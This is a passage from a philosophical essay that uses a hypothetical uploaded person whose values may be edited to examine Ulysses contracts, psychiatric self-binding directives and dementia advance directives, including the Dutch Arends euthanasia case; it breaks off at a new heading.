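Schelling attributes a less partisan test to Elster. Typically one self plans to restrain the other, while the other is absorbed in the present episode, and this is a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. The test works for Ulysses, but Ada can plan just as well in June as in January, and could hire a lawyer. After the edit, with every waking hour organized around her research, she may plan better than she did before.

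Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that competence comes in degrees. Someone can pass the usual test both when making the contract and when later refusing, yet be less competent the second time. Others might then give more weight to the more competent decision, or demand a higher standard before letting a refusal override a carefully considered contract. Standing and Lawlor are writing about people who have relapsed before and show early signs of relapsing again. Ada has no such history, and there is no reason to think she is less competent in June.

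They also argue that restraint can be temporary. Ulysses's crew could tell him that they will keep sailing for now, but that he is free to go back to the Sirens once he can no longer hear them. The contract then only delays him, which gives everyone time to find out whether he has really changed his mind. Delay works well for a directive not to edit. If Ada asks for the edit in June, the institute can tell her to ask again in August. It can't offer her the same assurance about a directive to edit, because by August she would be answering with the values the edit had given her.

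Franklin-Hall (2023) gives a more exact condition in *Binding the Self*. A person has authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier will is a better expression than her later will of the values she still holds at the later time. Ulysses at the mast presumably still wants to get home to his wife and son, and his nodding to be untied expresses that badly. The nobleman is no longer a socialist, so his wife should probably let him keep his land.

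This test gives different results for Ada's three contracts. In June she still loves music and her friends, as she did in January, and her refusal of the edit expresses those values at least as well as her earlier request for it. That counts against the directive to edit. If she had instead signed a directive not to edit, then asked for the edit after an exhausting month, the January directive might well express her values better than the later request.

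The directive to restore is a problem for the test. Once the edit has removed Ada's wish for free evenings, that wish is no longer hers in any obvious sense. Taken at face value, then, the test gives her January self no authority to have it restored, and the more thoroughly the institute edits her, the safer its work is from reversal. Avoiding that result requires explaining why values installed by an edit aren't fully hers, or why the old ones are still hers when she no longer feels them.

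### The debate over competent refusal

Many proposals in psychiatry avoid this problem by letting a contract take effect only once the patient has lost capacity. Gergel and Owen (2015) propose this for mania in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*. Bielby calls the harder kind of contract, which would override even a competent change of mind, "competence-insensitive".

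In 1982 the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser set out the case against contracts that would let a psychiatrist commit a patient who later refused treatment. Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, trace partly to her an early legal objection that such contracts make an initial consent absolutely binding on someone who is now resisting. Schelling concludes more broadly from her analysis that an arrangement that was good for these patients could damage principles that protect everyone else, because the contracts touch constitutional protections such as the right to travel and the ban on involuntary servitude.

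A case from the same year shows what a person can lose when others respect his later refusal. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the story of J.S., who had agreed to take part in a trial of an experimental medication and then refused. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent didn't override the refusal, and the unit withdrew him. When he was back on his antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. His plea is some evidence that the refusal didn't express what he cared about, but it comes from the same frame of mind as the original consent, so it can't be the only evidence.

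On the other side, the philosopher John Davis argues that carers should respect a person's ability to shape their life over time, because that person will live with the results. Tom Walker argues that a Ulysses contract can mean a patient receives treatment with consent even if the patient refuses it at the time, although he thinks safeguards are necessary. In *Reviving Ulysses contracts*, Spellecy (2003) answers the charge of paternalism by appealing to how people plan for the future.

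These defences suit someone with a recurring illness, who will recover from the episode and resume the life they had planned. They suit Ada less well, because people revise plans as well as make them, and she is also planning when she cancels the contract in June. Davis's appeal to the person who will live with the results is also much weaker when the edit determines how that person will feel about them. Walker still has to explain why Ada's consent remains in force after she has clearly tried to withdraw it.

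Lundahl and colleagues add that paternalism is still paternalism when the patient chose it in advance. She is refusing when staff detain or medicate her, and the staff are responsible for what they do. Lundahl and colleagues would require good reason to believe both that the patient can't decide for herself and that the treatment will help. They think both are too uncertain in borderline personality disorder, and they take no position on other diagnoses. The directive to edit fails this standard because Ada can decide for herself.

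Bielby offers a compromise in which the patient shares legal power with someone they trust and can still revoke the contract, but with constraints. The nobleman's document works roughly this way, since he can revoke it if his wife agrees. Ada could name a friend outside the institute who must approve any request for an edit. If the friend were too cautious, Ada would remain unedited and could try to persuade the friend. But if Ada needed the friend's approval to *refuse* an edit, she could lose her values because the friend withheld it.

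### Holding someone back and changing their mind

The argument for enforcement also assumes too quickly that if an earlier instruction has more authority, others may carry it out by any means it names. Ulysses's men could reconsider while he kept nodding at them to untie him. When they did, he could still judge by his own standards whether to thank or curse them. Schelling's examples of self-restraint range from wiring one's jaw shut to castration and lobotomy, which he describes as ways of permanently changing motives. Both a wired jaw and a lobotomy can stop someone from doing something later, but a lobotomy may do so by removing the desire to do it.

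Changing a motive isn't always worse than restraint. For someone who has contracted to give up smoking, a painless procedure that removes the craving could well be kinder than a month in a locked room. Many smokers who beg for a cigarette have no argument for smoking and would be glad to lose the craving, but Ada can explain in June why she wants her evenings, and the edit would remove her reasons as well as her complaint.

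Mistakes are also harder to discover after an edit. If the crew had been wrong about Ulysses, and he really had decided to spend his life with the Sirens, he could have told them so an hour later. But once an edit has made Ada devoted, she won't complain even if it was a mistake. So her June refusal should stand, however carefully she drafted the contract in January. A directive not to edit carries much less risk, because Ada can still argue against it, although it should have an exception for emergencies she couldn't have foreseen.

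The directive to restore is harder to justify, because the institute would again be changing someone who objects and who can make a reasonable case for the life she now has. She agreed to the edit only for a fixed term, which is a strong reason to restore her. But her signature is not enough to justify restoring her, since she signed the directive to edit just as freely. Whoever restores her also needs a reason to give less weight to an objection that the edit produced.

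The nobleman asked his wife only to withhold her consent to revoking the document. Suppose he had also made her promise that, when he was fifty, she would slip a medicine into his tea to make him a socialist again. Many people who admired her for refusing to revoke the document would be appalled if she gave him the medicine. His authority can't explain the different reactions, since the same young man extracted both promises for the same reason, but the two cases differ in what she would be doing to her husband.

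## Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatrists sometimes medicate patients who are objecting, on instructions the same patients gave months earlier in a self-binding directive, although most people would be appalled if the nobleman's wife put medicine in his tea. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe this as a psychiatric advance directive with a clause consenting to involuntary admission and treatment under stated conditions. It suits illnesses such as bipolar disorder, in which people may lose capacity during an episode and regain it afterwards. If any existing practice supports enforcing Ada's contracts, it is probably this one.

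### From signature to discharge

Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, and a new statute changed the rules in 2020. A patient must be at least 16 and writes the directive while well, with the clinician who treats them. An independent doctor must confirm that the patient has capacity. For someone with manic episodes, the triggers for treatment might be several nights without sleep and many online orders. The directive must state these triggers, which treatment the patient wants, how long it may continue against their will and when it must stop. It must also name contact persons and say how long it stays valid, according to *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which covers eleven jurisdictions.

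Two years later, she has been up for three nights and won't see anyone. Somebody has to notice that the signs she described have appeared, and if she refuses care, a court has to authorize it. The directive helps by lowering the threshold for compulsory care, which in the Netherlands normally requires what the law calls serious disadvantage, such as danger to the patient or to others. One patient told van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), who interviewed Dutch patients and professionals, that their episodes never got that far, so without a directive nobody could have admitted them.

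Once the court agrees, clinicians give the treatment she chose until she meets her own conditions for stopping or the time runs out. The original rules allowed six weeks at most (Staatsblad, the Dutch official gazette, 2006). She can revoke the directive in writing when she is well, but not in the circumstances she wrote it for. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) lists this limit on revocation as one difference between self-binding and ordinary directives.

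Hardly anyone in the Netherlands uses these directives. Scholten and colleagues report that authorization can take more than four weeks, while a person can become seriously ill within days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once. Authorization should have taken three days but didn't come in time. Some clinicians have concluded that the paperwork isn't worth it. Van Melle and colleagues could find only seven patients with a directive to interview. Berghmans and van der Zanden had warned in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules would threaten the patient empowerment that self-binding was meant to bring. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster route, in which the patient's trusted person and psychiatrist apply together and a judge hears the patient and decides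 within 24 hours.

### Other ways to bind a patient, or a doctor

The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) requires everyone who writes a directive to say whether they want to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. If they choose not to and have already consented to admission, a hospital may admit them even if they now refuse. First, a clinician at the hospital and a second professional must find that they lack capacity, and the clinician must record that no less restrictive setting would do. Someone must reassess their capacity within 120 hours. If they have regained it, they can leave unless another law allows the hospital to keep them. The directive can't authorize more than 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period.

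The statute also contains an exception. If a patient asks to be discharged and also takes some action to show that she wants to leave, the hospital must discharge her, and nobody may restrain her to prevent it. So the hospital can hold her to the directive while she only demands to go home, but not once she picks up her bag and heads for the door. Doctors may still detain her under the ordinary commitment law if she meets its criteria.

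In Germany, people can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and clinicians must respect a valid refusal even if the patient is in hospital involuntarily. Of the eleven jurisdictions that Gloeckler and colleagues compared, Germany is the only one where doctors can't override such a refusal because the patient is a danger to themselves. But people can't order their own compulsory treatment in advance, because any treatment against a patient's current wishes has to meet the usual legal criteria. In effect, Germany enforces something like a directive not to edit, but not the other two kinds. Because refusals are binding, German hospitals have had to confine people who were dangerous to others without being able to treat them.

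England and Wales have no law on self-binding. A patient can ask in writing for early assessment and admission, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary. The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which became law in December 2025, introduces "advance choice documents", in which a person with capacity records their decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or treatment for a time when they lack capacity. Health bodies will have to provide information about the documents and arrange help with writing them. Clinicians will have to consider them and, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, will need a reason not to follow one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists notes in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) that there will be no statutory right to make an advance choice document,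 though a parliamentary committee had recommended one.

A patient could therefore use an advance choice document to ask for compulsory treatment, but the request wouldn't oblige anyone to provide it. The section on these documents was not among the few that came into force in February 2026. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no timetable for the rest, and the law firm Hempsons, in *The Mental Health Act 2025*, thinks most changes are unlikely for about two years.

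### Jessica's directive

The first published case report of someone using a self-binding directive in a crisis appeared only in February 2026. In *Ulysses looks back* (2026), Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues describe a woman in her fifties, whom they call Jessica, who took part in a pilot project in South East London. She had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and had been in hospital four times. She was about to start a new job and didn't want to lose it to another manic episode.

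Jessica drafted her directive with a facilitator and then met her psychiatrist and a relative to finish it. At that meeting she still had capacity, but she seemed low and found it hard to imagine recovering, so they postponed the work until she felt better. In the finished document, from August 2021, she said that she needed to be in hospital if she became psychotically manic. She listed the drugs she could tolerate and warned against olanzapine, which makes her gain weight and which she tends to stop taking when manic. She also described how she talks and behaves when she can no longer make decisions about her care.

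When she later became manic, she accepted the plan at first but rejected it as she got worse, arguing that it didn't count because she had written it while depressed. Her argument was good and partly true, but the document also contained her own note that the depression had lifted and a psychiatrist's assessment that she had capacity at the time. Doctors eventually detained her. Almost a year later, when she was well again, she stood by her original instructions and made some changes. The assessment at her home had frightened her, and she asked that the police come only if needed.

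The case also shows how easily a directive can go unread. Jessica dealt with at least 13 professionals on her way to hospital, and only two of them used the document in planning her treatment. Both belonged to a team with psychiatrists involved in the pilot, so the directive would probably have been used less elsewhere. One willing patient's case can't show how often such directives work, but hers is useful because it covers the whole sequence, from writing the directive to revising it after a crisis.

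### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest study of patients' views is *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who said they had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Asked whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 77% said definitely or probably yes. Respondents were then asked why. The researchers analysed 565 written answers, and 82% of the people who gave them endorsed self-binding. Of those endorsers, 89% said one reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

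People who had been through compulsory treatment did not seem to oppose self-binding. Doctors had formally detained 36% of the people who endorsed it at some point, compared with 25% of those who rejected it. Among the 65 people who rejected it, 40% argued that their thinking during an episode is still valid. One wrote that they are happy and productive when manic and move their life on in ways they couldn't in hospital. This person expected a psychiatrist to press them to sign up for treatment of mania anyway.

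The sample is a poor guide to patients in general. The response rate, counting carers who filled in a parallel questionnaire, was under 6%, and people who already cared about advance planning were probably more likely to answer. Most of the 565 were white British women, and they were well educated. The 82% figure also overstates endorsement a little, because the analysis of written answers includes only 31% of the ambivalent respondents, compared with 64% of the endorsers.

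The question's wording is another limitation. Respondents were asked whether they would want their care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, with no mention of detention or forced medication. Some clearly had these in mind, but others may have been endorsing something less coercive.

Stakeholders in other countries take a similar view. Scholten and colleagues compared studies conducted between 2017 and 2021 in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They found that patients, relatives and professionals mostly favoured self-binding directives and worried about practical problems, such as a directive being out of date or stored in a filing system the hospital can't open. Few people raised the philosophers' worry that the person who signs the directive and the person who later refuses treatment might be different selves.

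A directive can also work without force. Patients, relatives and professionals all described using one to remind someone who was becoming ill of what they had wanted, so that the person accepted help voluntarily. There would also be nothing wrong with the institute showing Ada her January contract in June and asking whether she had forgotten anything, as long as she could still say no.

The academic literature is more divided. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and sorted their reasons for and against the directives. Supporters argue that the directives promote autonomy and wellbeing, reduce harm and coercion, and improve relationships. Critics argue that they diminish autonomy, cause harm, raise problems about personal identity and are hard to implement. Both sides appeal to autonomy because critics mostly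 mean freedom from interference now, while supporters mean being able to live by one's own plans over the years.

### Evidence from trials

Nobody has yet run a large controlled trial of self-binding directives, but there are trials of ordinary psychiatric advance directives and of crisis plans that patients write with their clinicians. Gloeckler and colleagues cite two systematic reviews (de Jong et al., 2016; Molyneaux et al., 2019) and a study (Tinland et al., 2022) as showing that psychiatric advance directives reduce the rate of compulsory admission.

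The benefit probably depends on whether clinicians use the plans. In discussing Jessica's case, Stephenson and colleagues cite Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), who identified clinicians' lack of engagement as a key barrier.

These trials give only indirect support to self-binding. They suggest that helping people plan for a crisis can keep some of them out of compulsory care, but they don't test what happens when clinicians use a plan to override a refusal. Compulsory admission is also an awkward measure of success for a self-binding directive, since the patient may have written the directive to request admission. A better trial would measure whether patients kept the jobs, savings and marriages they had wanted to protect.

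### Acting before capacity has clearly gone

A self-binding directive is most useful early in an episode, when treatment can still prevent the damage. But the person is also most likely to have decision-making capacity then, and Scholten and colleagues assume that overriding a competent refusal would be impermissible. If clinicians wait until they are certain the person lacks capacity, the directive may lose most of its benefit.

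Gergel and colleagues reply that patients themselves describe a definite shift when they become ill. Only 12 of the 565 worried about confirming that capacity had gone before anyone used the directive. This is good evidence that people recognize a severe episode in hindsight, but weaker evidence that anyone can spot the change as it begins. One Dutch patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient admitted that it was hard to tell where normal excitement ended. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to say that things were going wrong. Staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

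The most promising answer is to have patients describe their own signs of lost capacity, as Jessica did, and to involve someone who has seen them ill before. Washington's rules add a sensible default. If nobody completes the capacity assessment within 48 hours of a request, the law treats the person as having capacity. Some early treatment will come too late under this rule, but the alternative is to let clinicians override people who may simply have changed their minds.

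### Pressure to sign

Someone who helps write a directive may have an interest in what it says. Relatives may want a quieter house, and a clinician may want a more compliant patient. One psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner had no such disability. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should monitor each other's influence. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a trusted person or a neutral party, such as a peer support worker.

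Few of the British respondents mentioned this danger, which Gergel and colleagues take as a sign that outsiders may exaggerate patients' vulnerability. They may be right about most people on the mailing list, but people who are controlled by someone else are less likely to answer a survey about it. One respondent did write that their family was very controlling and that being committed to a directive forever was a daunting thought.

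Washington's law deals with the problem more directly. Nobody may make a directive a condition of receiving health services, and nobody who would benefit financially from the treatment may witness one. Ada's institute would fail both tests if it offered her computing time in return for her signature and had the director witness it.

### The disability-rights objection

A more basic objection comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which interprets the UN's disability convention. As Gergel and colleagues report, the committee has called for an end to involuntary treatment and mental capacity assessments. It regards capacity as a controversial idea that depends on social and political context, and holds that denying someone legal power because of impaired decision-making is discrimination. It also says that all people with disabilities have the right to plan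 in advance.

These positions are hard to combine in Jessica's case. She planned for doctors to override her, then told them not to. If nobody may ask whether she has capacity, it isn't clear on what grounds they could follow the plan instead of the refusal. Gloeckler and colleagues note that the committee's reading of the convention is contested, and think advance planning can support people's legal rights without abandoning the idea of capacity.

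Gergel and colleagues also point out that many patients want to be able to bind themselves. A majority can't vote away a minority's rights, but patients who object to self-binding can decline to sign. The survey can't settle the harder case of someone who signs and later objects. The committee is surely right, though, that those who assess capacity have power over those they assess. An institute that wanted to override Ada's refusal would have an incentive to find that she lacked capacity in June.

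### When the patient can decide both times

Borderline personality disorder is a test case for whether self-binding can extend to people who usually keep their capacity. Lundahl and colleagues describe patients who come to Swedish emergency units and ask for compulsory admission because they fear acting on suicidal impulses and don't trust themselves to stay if they are free to leave. The psychiatrist must then choose between detaining a competent person and risking a death.

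Lundahl and colleagues question whether detention is the safe choice. They argue that there is no evidence that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide, and that taking over their decisions may make it harder for them to learn to cope with the next crisis. They also doubt that the request for detention comes from the patient's "authentic" self. People tend to call a wish authentic when they like its consequences, and a self-destructive impulse may be as much a person's own as the wish to resist it.

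They concede that nobody knows whether a very short detention, for example until the next morning, does the same harm. That leaves some room for a doctor to keep a frightened patient overnight, but it doesn't support a standing contract to override her whenever she changes her mind. Ada's position is closer to these patients' than to Jessica's.

### What carries over to an uploaded person

Jessica's directive draws much of its authority from her history. She had been manic before, so she knew what she was likely to say and what she stood to lose. She and her doctors could recognize her recovery. She could then reread the directive with the crisis fresh in her memory and change whatever had gone badly. A Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues about learning more with every episode and making the directive more specific each time.

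Almost none of this applies to Ada's directive to edit. Her refusal in June isn't part of a recurring episode, and carrying out the directive doesn't return her to the state in which she signed it. The psychiatric precedent therefore doesn't support the institute in overriding her.

It might support a directive for a much smaller edit. Suppose Ada has booked the removal of her fear of spiders four times, panicked each time as the edit was about to begin, and booked again the next morning. She has a history of episodes, and after each one she reliably recovers and has a chance to reconsider. If the panic takes away her capacity for a few minutes, a directive to go ahead despite the panic looks much like Jessica's.

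The case for a self-binding directive is strongest when the directive forbids an edit. Ada might ask to be made devoted at the end of every quarter, after weeks of late nights, and lose interest after a few days' rest. Her situation would then have all the features that support a psychiatric directive. If she keeps asking after a long holiday, she isn't having an episode, and she should be able to replace the directive. India makes people wait three months before they can replace a psychiatric directive. Gloeckler and colleagues question whether that is fair to psychiatric patients, since other patients don't face the same delay. But a similar wait would suit an edit that Ada might never want to reverse. Without an exception for emergencies, she could end up like the German patients whom hospitals can confine but not treat.

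Some of these supports also apply to the directive to restore. The institute could check Ada's restored values against a record from January, which no psychiatrist can do. If she remembered her edited months, she could revise the directive before trying again. She could also build up a history by being edited for a day, then a week, then a month. But the first restoration would have no history behind it. Restoring her also wouldn't be a return to health, because the edited Ada isn't ill. Dutch clinicians could wait for the teacher's mania to pass and then ask her what she wanted, though waiting would do terrible harm. The institute couldn't do the same with Ada, because her edit wouldn't wear off.

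## Directives over a permanently changed person

Dementia is the closest medical example of a permanent change to the mind. Someone newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease can write down what she wants done once she can no longer decide. Jessica could reread and correct her directive after the crisis, but a person with advanced dementia does not recover enough to do the same. Whoever applies her directive has to decide without her help how much weight to give it.

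According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the usual legal approach is to follow the patient's directive if there is one. If there isn't, a surrogate who decides on the patient's behalf tries to work out what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate asks what would generally be good for the patient only if the patient's choice can't be worked out. Lawyers first developed these methods for patients who had lost consciousness. Unlike someone in a persistent vegetative state, many people with dementia have new wishes that can conflict with their old instructions.

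### Margo's two kinds of interest

Early in his medical training, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a 55-year-old woman with advanced dementia. *Losing persons*, an article on pastoral care, quotes his description of her as carefree and one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while fully competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she got after developing Alzheimer's disease, or even asking to be killed. Dworkin thinks that if she then got pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, her doctors should follow the document.

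His argument depends on distinguishing experiential interests from critical ones. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry or, in an example from *Eudaimonia and well-being*, of a warm heater on a cold day. Critical interests are interests in having the things one values come about, including the plans that give a life its overall shape. An experiential interest lapses once the person can no longer enjoy the thing, so there is no point in giving a grown woman the dolls she loved at six. But if a sailor cares that his wooden boat survives him, other people can still serve that critical interest after he dies by preserving the boat for his sake.

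Dworkin then gives two reasons for siding with the earlier Margo. The first is autonomy, which he understands as the ability to act from one's own character and convictions. Someone who can't follow a complicated medical decision may still have this ability, since she may manage everyday choices well. But someone who can no longer direct any part of her life by her own convictions has lost it, and authority over her affairs stays with the person she was. The second reason is Margo's own good. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains that Dworkin thinks Margo still has her old critical interests even though she has forgotten them, and that they matter more to how well her life goes than her present pleasures do. On his view, respect for Margo's autonomy and concern for her good both favour withholding the antibiotics.

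Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, accept much of this but object that Dworkin doesn't distinguish killing from letting die. They argue that treating Margo against her earlier refusal would violate her autonomy, but declining to kill her would not, because nobody has a right to be killed. A similar distinction separates Ada's directive not to edit from her other two.

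### What Margo cares about now

Rebecca Dresser, who also opposed Ulysses contracts in psychiatry, thinks surrogates should look forward, because a decision made today can change only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that the patient's past wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can change that now. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences* describes Dresser's proposed standard as a systematic assessment of the patient's current interests. Dignity and privacy matter a great deal to most competent adults, but they may play no part in the well-being of someone with severe dementia, so honouring that person's old preferences about them could do serious harm.

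Dworkin uses the sailor's boat to answer the claim that past interests can no longer be satisfied. The example shows that they sometimes can. But preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following Margo's document would deprive her of the rest of a life she is enjoying, so the example doesn't settle how much a past interest should weigh against a present one.

Agnieszka Jaworska agrees with Dworkin that values matter more than passing pleasures, but thinks he overlooks the values that a person with dementia can still hold. His idea of autonomy combines the ability to value something with the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to act on values long before the ability to hold them. A woman may have prized her independence and wanted no life-prolonging treatment if she lost it. In the middle stages of the disease,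 she may forget what she was doing five minutes ago but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska would base decisions about her treatment on her present attachment to her family, and have the surrogate work out what it requires in practice.

We can't tell from a student's account of Margo's good mood whether she passes this test, since she might enjoy her days without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense. But Jaworska also argues that an interest in staying alive can sometimes prevail even when the patient no longer counts as a person. She reasons that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. Seana Shiffrin requires even less of the patient, holding that others have reason to protect a patient's choices as long as the patient can use them to control her own experiences.

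In *Still There*, Carter asks whether the patient's present values are authentically hers, and treats feeling alienated from them as a sign that they aren't. On this view, people with dementia can really change their values, and a surrogate should compare the values behind a directive with those the patient expresses now. If the patient is plainly content, the surrogate may have to overrule the directive.

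The edited Ada would do well on all these tests. She is happy, so Dresser's standard favours leaving her as she is. She values her research and can act on that value without a surrogate. She doesn't feel alienated from her devotion, or the institute would hardly have called the edit a success. Carter's test is reasonable for dementia, where nobody chooses what the patient will be content with, but less so for Ada, because the institute made that choice for her.

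### Whether the directive binds someone else

Dresser also raises the possibility that Margo isn't the woman who signed the directive. If a person lasts only while links of memory and character remain strong enough, as on the account Parfit applied to the Russian nobleman, severe dementia may end one person and leave another in the same body. The directive would then have been signed by someone else, who would have no authority to refuse antibiotics for Margo. *Navigating Dementia and Delirium* calls this apparently the most challenging objection to dementia directives.

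Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue in *Deciding for Others* (1990) that an advance directive can sometimes keep its authority even if the person who signed it has ceased to exist. If her successor is still a person, they think the signer has no authority, because such authority would let one person take over another's affairs. But if the successor is no longer a person, they think the signer keeps "something like a property right" over what happens to her, similar to people's right to decide what happens to their own corpse. Unlike a corpse, though, the successor can still enjoy and want things, and according to the encyclopedia entry, extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial.

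Jeff McMahan drops the claim that there are two individuals but keeps part of the worry. He thinks the special concern we have for our own past and future should weaken as our psychological links to them weaken, so the signer and the patient have only a slight stake in each other. He still sides with the signer, partly because her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. But he assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live, and Margo's case makes that hard to accept.

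Wijsbek and Nys reject the premise. They concede that a woman with severe dementia may no longer be the same *person*, or a person at all, but argue that she is the same human being. Her family and nurses worry about what has happened to *her*. If humans were essentially persons, a new human being would come into existence whenever someone's dementia became bad enough, which would be very odd. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer’s, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends a general policy of enforcing directives on normative rather than metaphysical grounds. Where a directive is vague, he would let the patient's proxy evaluate her life as a whole, including what her character as a person with dementia adds to it or takes away. This division of labour seems sensible, since hospitals have to make decisions while philosophers still disagree about identity.

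### The same dilemma for Ada

Of Ada's three contracts, the directive to restore is most like a dementia directive, because it is the one that applies to her after she has changed. Suppose the devoted Ada objects in June to being restored.

Perhaps the edit was so large that the woman objecting is a different person from the January Ada. She is certainly a person, since she writes papers and can explain why she wants to be left alone. If she is a different one, the January Ada has no authority over her under Buchanan and Brock's reply. Restoring the old values would also be much worse than overriding a wish, because it would end one person's existence to bring another back.

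If the woman objecting is still Ada, she is competent to revoke the directive. Wijsbek and Nys point out that even Dworkin's argument applies only to someone who hasn't revoked her directive while competent. Whether or not she is still Ada, the directive fails unless there is some special reason to disregard what she says now.

We can't use the biological answer to decide which description is right, because Ada has no body that stays the same while her mind changes. The nearest substitute would be the continuous running of her program, but an operator can stop a program, restore an old save or run two copies at once, and it isn't obvious which of the results would be Ada. Barzun's kind of answer is more useful, because there might be good practical reasons to treat her as one person throughout, such as letting her keep her savings. But she is then back in the position of a competent person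 who has changed her mind.

The institute could also abuse Buchanan and Brock's property right, which gives the signer more control over a badly damaged successor than over a slightly damaged one. If the institute held a directive from Ada that it wanted to carry out, it could gain the authority to do so by editing her until she no longer counted as a person. Nobody can exploit the right this way in dementia, because nobody decides how far the disease will go. At the least, such a right should never benefit whoever caused the damage.

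The dementia precedent would help Ada in one case. If the edit went wrong and left her frightened and too confused to follow a conversation, Dworkin would support a directive to restore her, and Dresser probably would too, because restoration would relieve her present distress. It would also give Ada back the ability to say whether restoring her was right, which no dementia directive can do for a patient.

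### The Dutch case

The Netherlands has had to decide what to do when a patient's directive and her later words conflict. In 2016 Marinou Arends, a geriatrician, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and Mrs. Cornel was determined to avoid this. After her own diagnosis in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat aware. In January 2015 she revised it to ask for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. The new wording may reflect doctors' guidelines at the time, which required patients to confirm the wish before receiving the drugs.

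She entered a nursing home in March 2016 and was miserable there. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She said about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far.

Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family, who all agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her conditions had been met. On the morning of her death, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her what was about to happen. As Arends injected the next drug, Mrs. Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

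Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, follows the case through five bodies. A euthanasia review committee found the written request too unclear to act on, and thought that Arends should have stopped when her patient moved. A regional disciplinary board reprimanded her, objecting particularly to her statement that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs. Cornel had said no. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors charged Arends in the first criminal case against a doctor under the 2002 euthanasia law, but the district court acquitted her in 2019. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that the case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, with no further criminal consequences for her.

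In April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the acquittal and, in a second judgment, quashed the warning. It held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from someone who can no longer form and express a will because of advanced dementia. The request must specifically cover that situation, but doctors may consider the patient's circumstances as well as the wording when interpreting it. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Likely unpredictable behavior can justify giving the patient medication beforehand.

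What the patient says or does may still prevent the euthanasia, because it may show that her condition isn't the one she described in her request. But according to Buijsen, the court's ruling means that once she can no longer form a will on the matter, doctors needn't automatically treat an objection as withdrawing the request.

The ruling is narrower than Dworkin's theory, since a Dutch doctor couldn't lawfully end the life of a contented Margo because she isn't suffering unbearably. Wijsbek and Nys support the court partly because Mrs. Cornel's critical and experiential interests both favored ending her life. They still find the opposite reaction compelling, and write that killing a conscious person who doesn't know what is about to happen "smacks of murder".

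Other reactions were mixed. According to the Associated Press (2020), the Dutch euthanasia society NVVE said the decision should help doctors feel supported. Cardinal Eijk (2020), responding for the Dutch bishops, thought it might make doctors more uncertain about patients with advanced dementia, but feared it wouldn't reduce euthanasia overall. Buijsen objects that the court relied on twenty-year-old parliamentary papers and never mentioned fundamental rights, although European human rights law requires states to protect people who can't freely decide to die. He allows that the court's interpretation may be right but thinks the court failed to show this.

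Doctors had seldom acted on such directives before the ruling. Buijsen counted 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia that doctors reported between 2012 and 2019, and only 14 were based on a written directive.

### Quebec's rule on resistance

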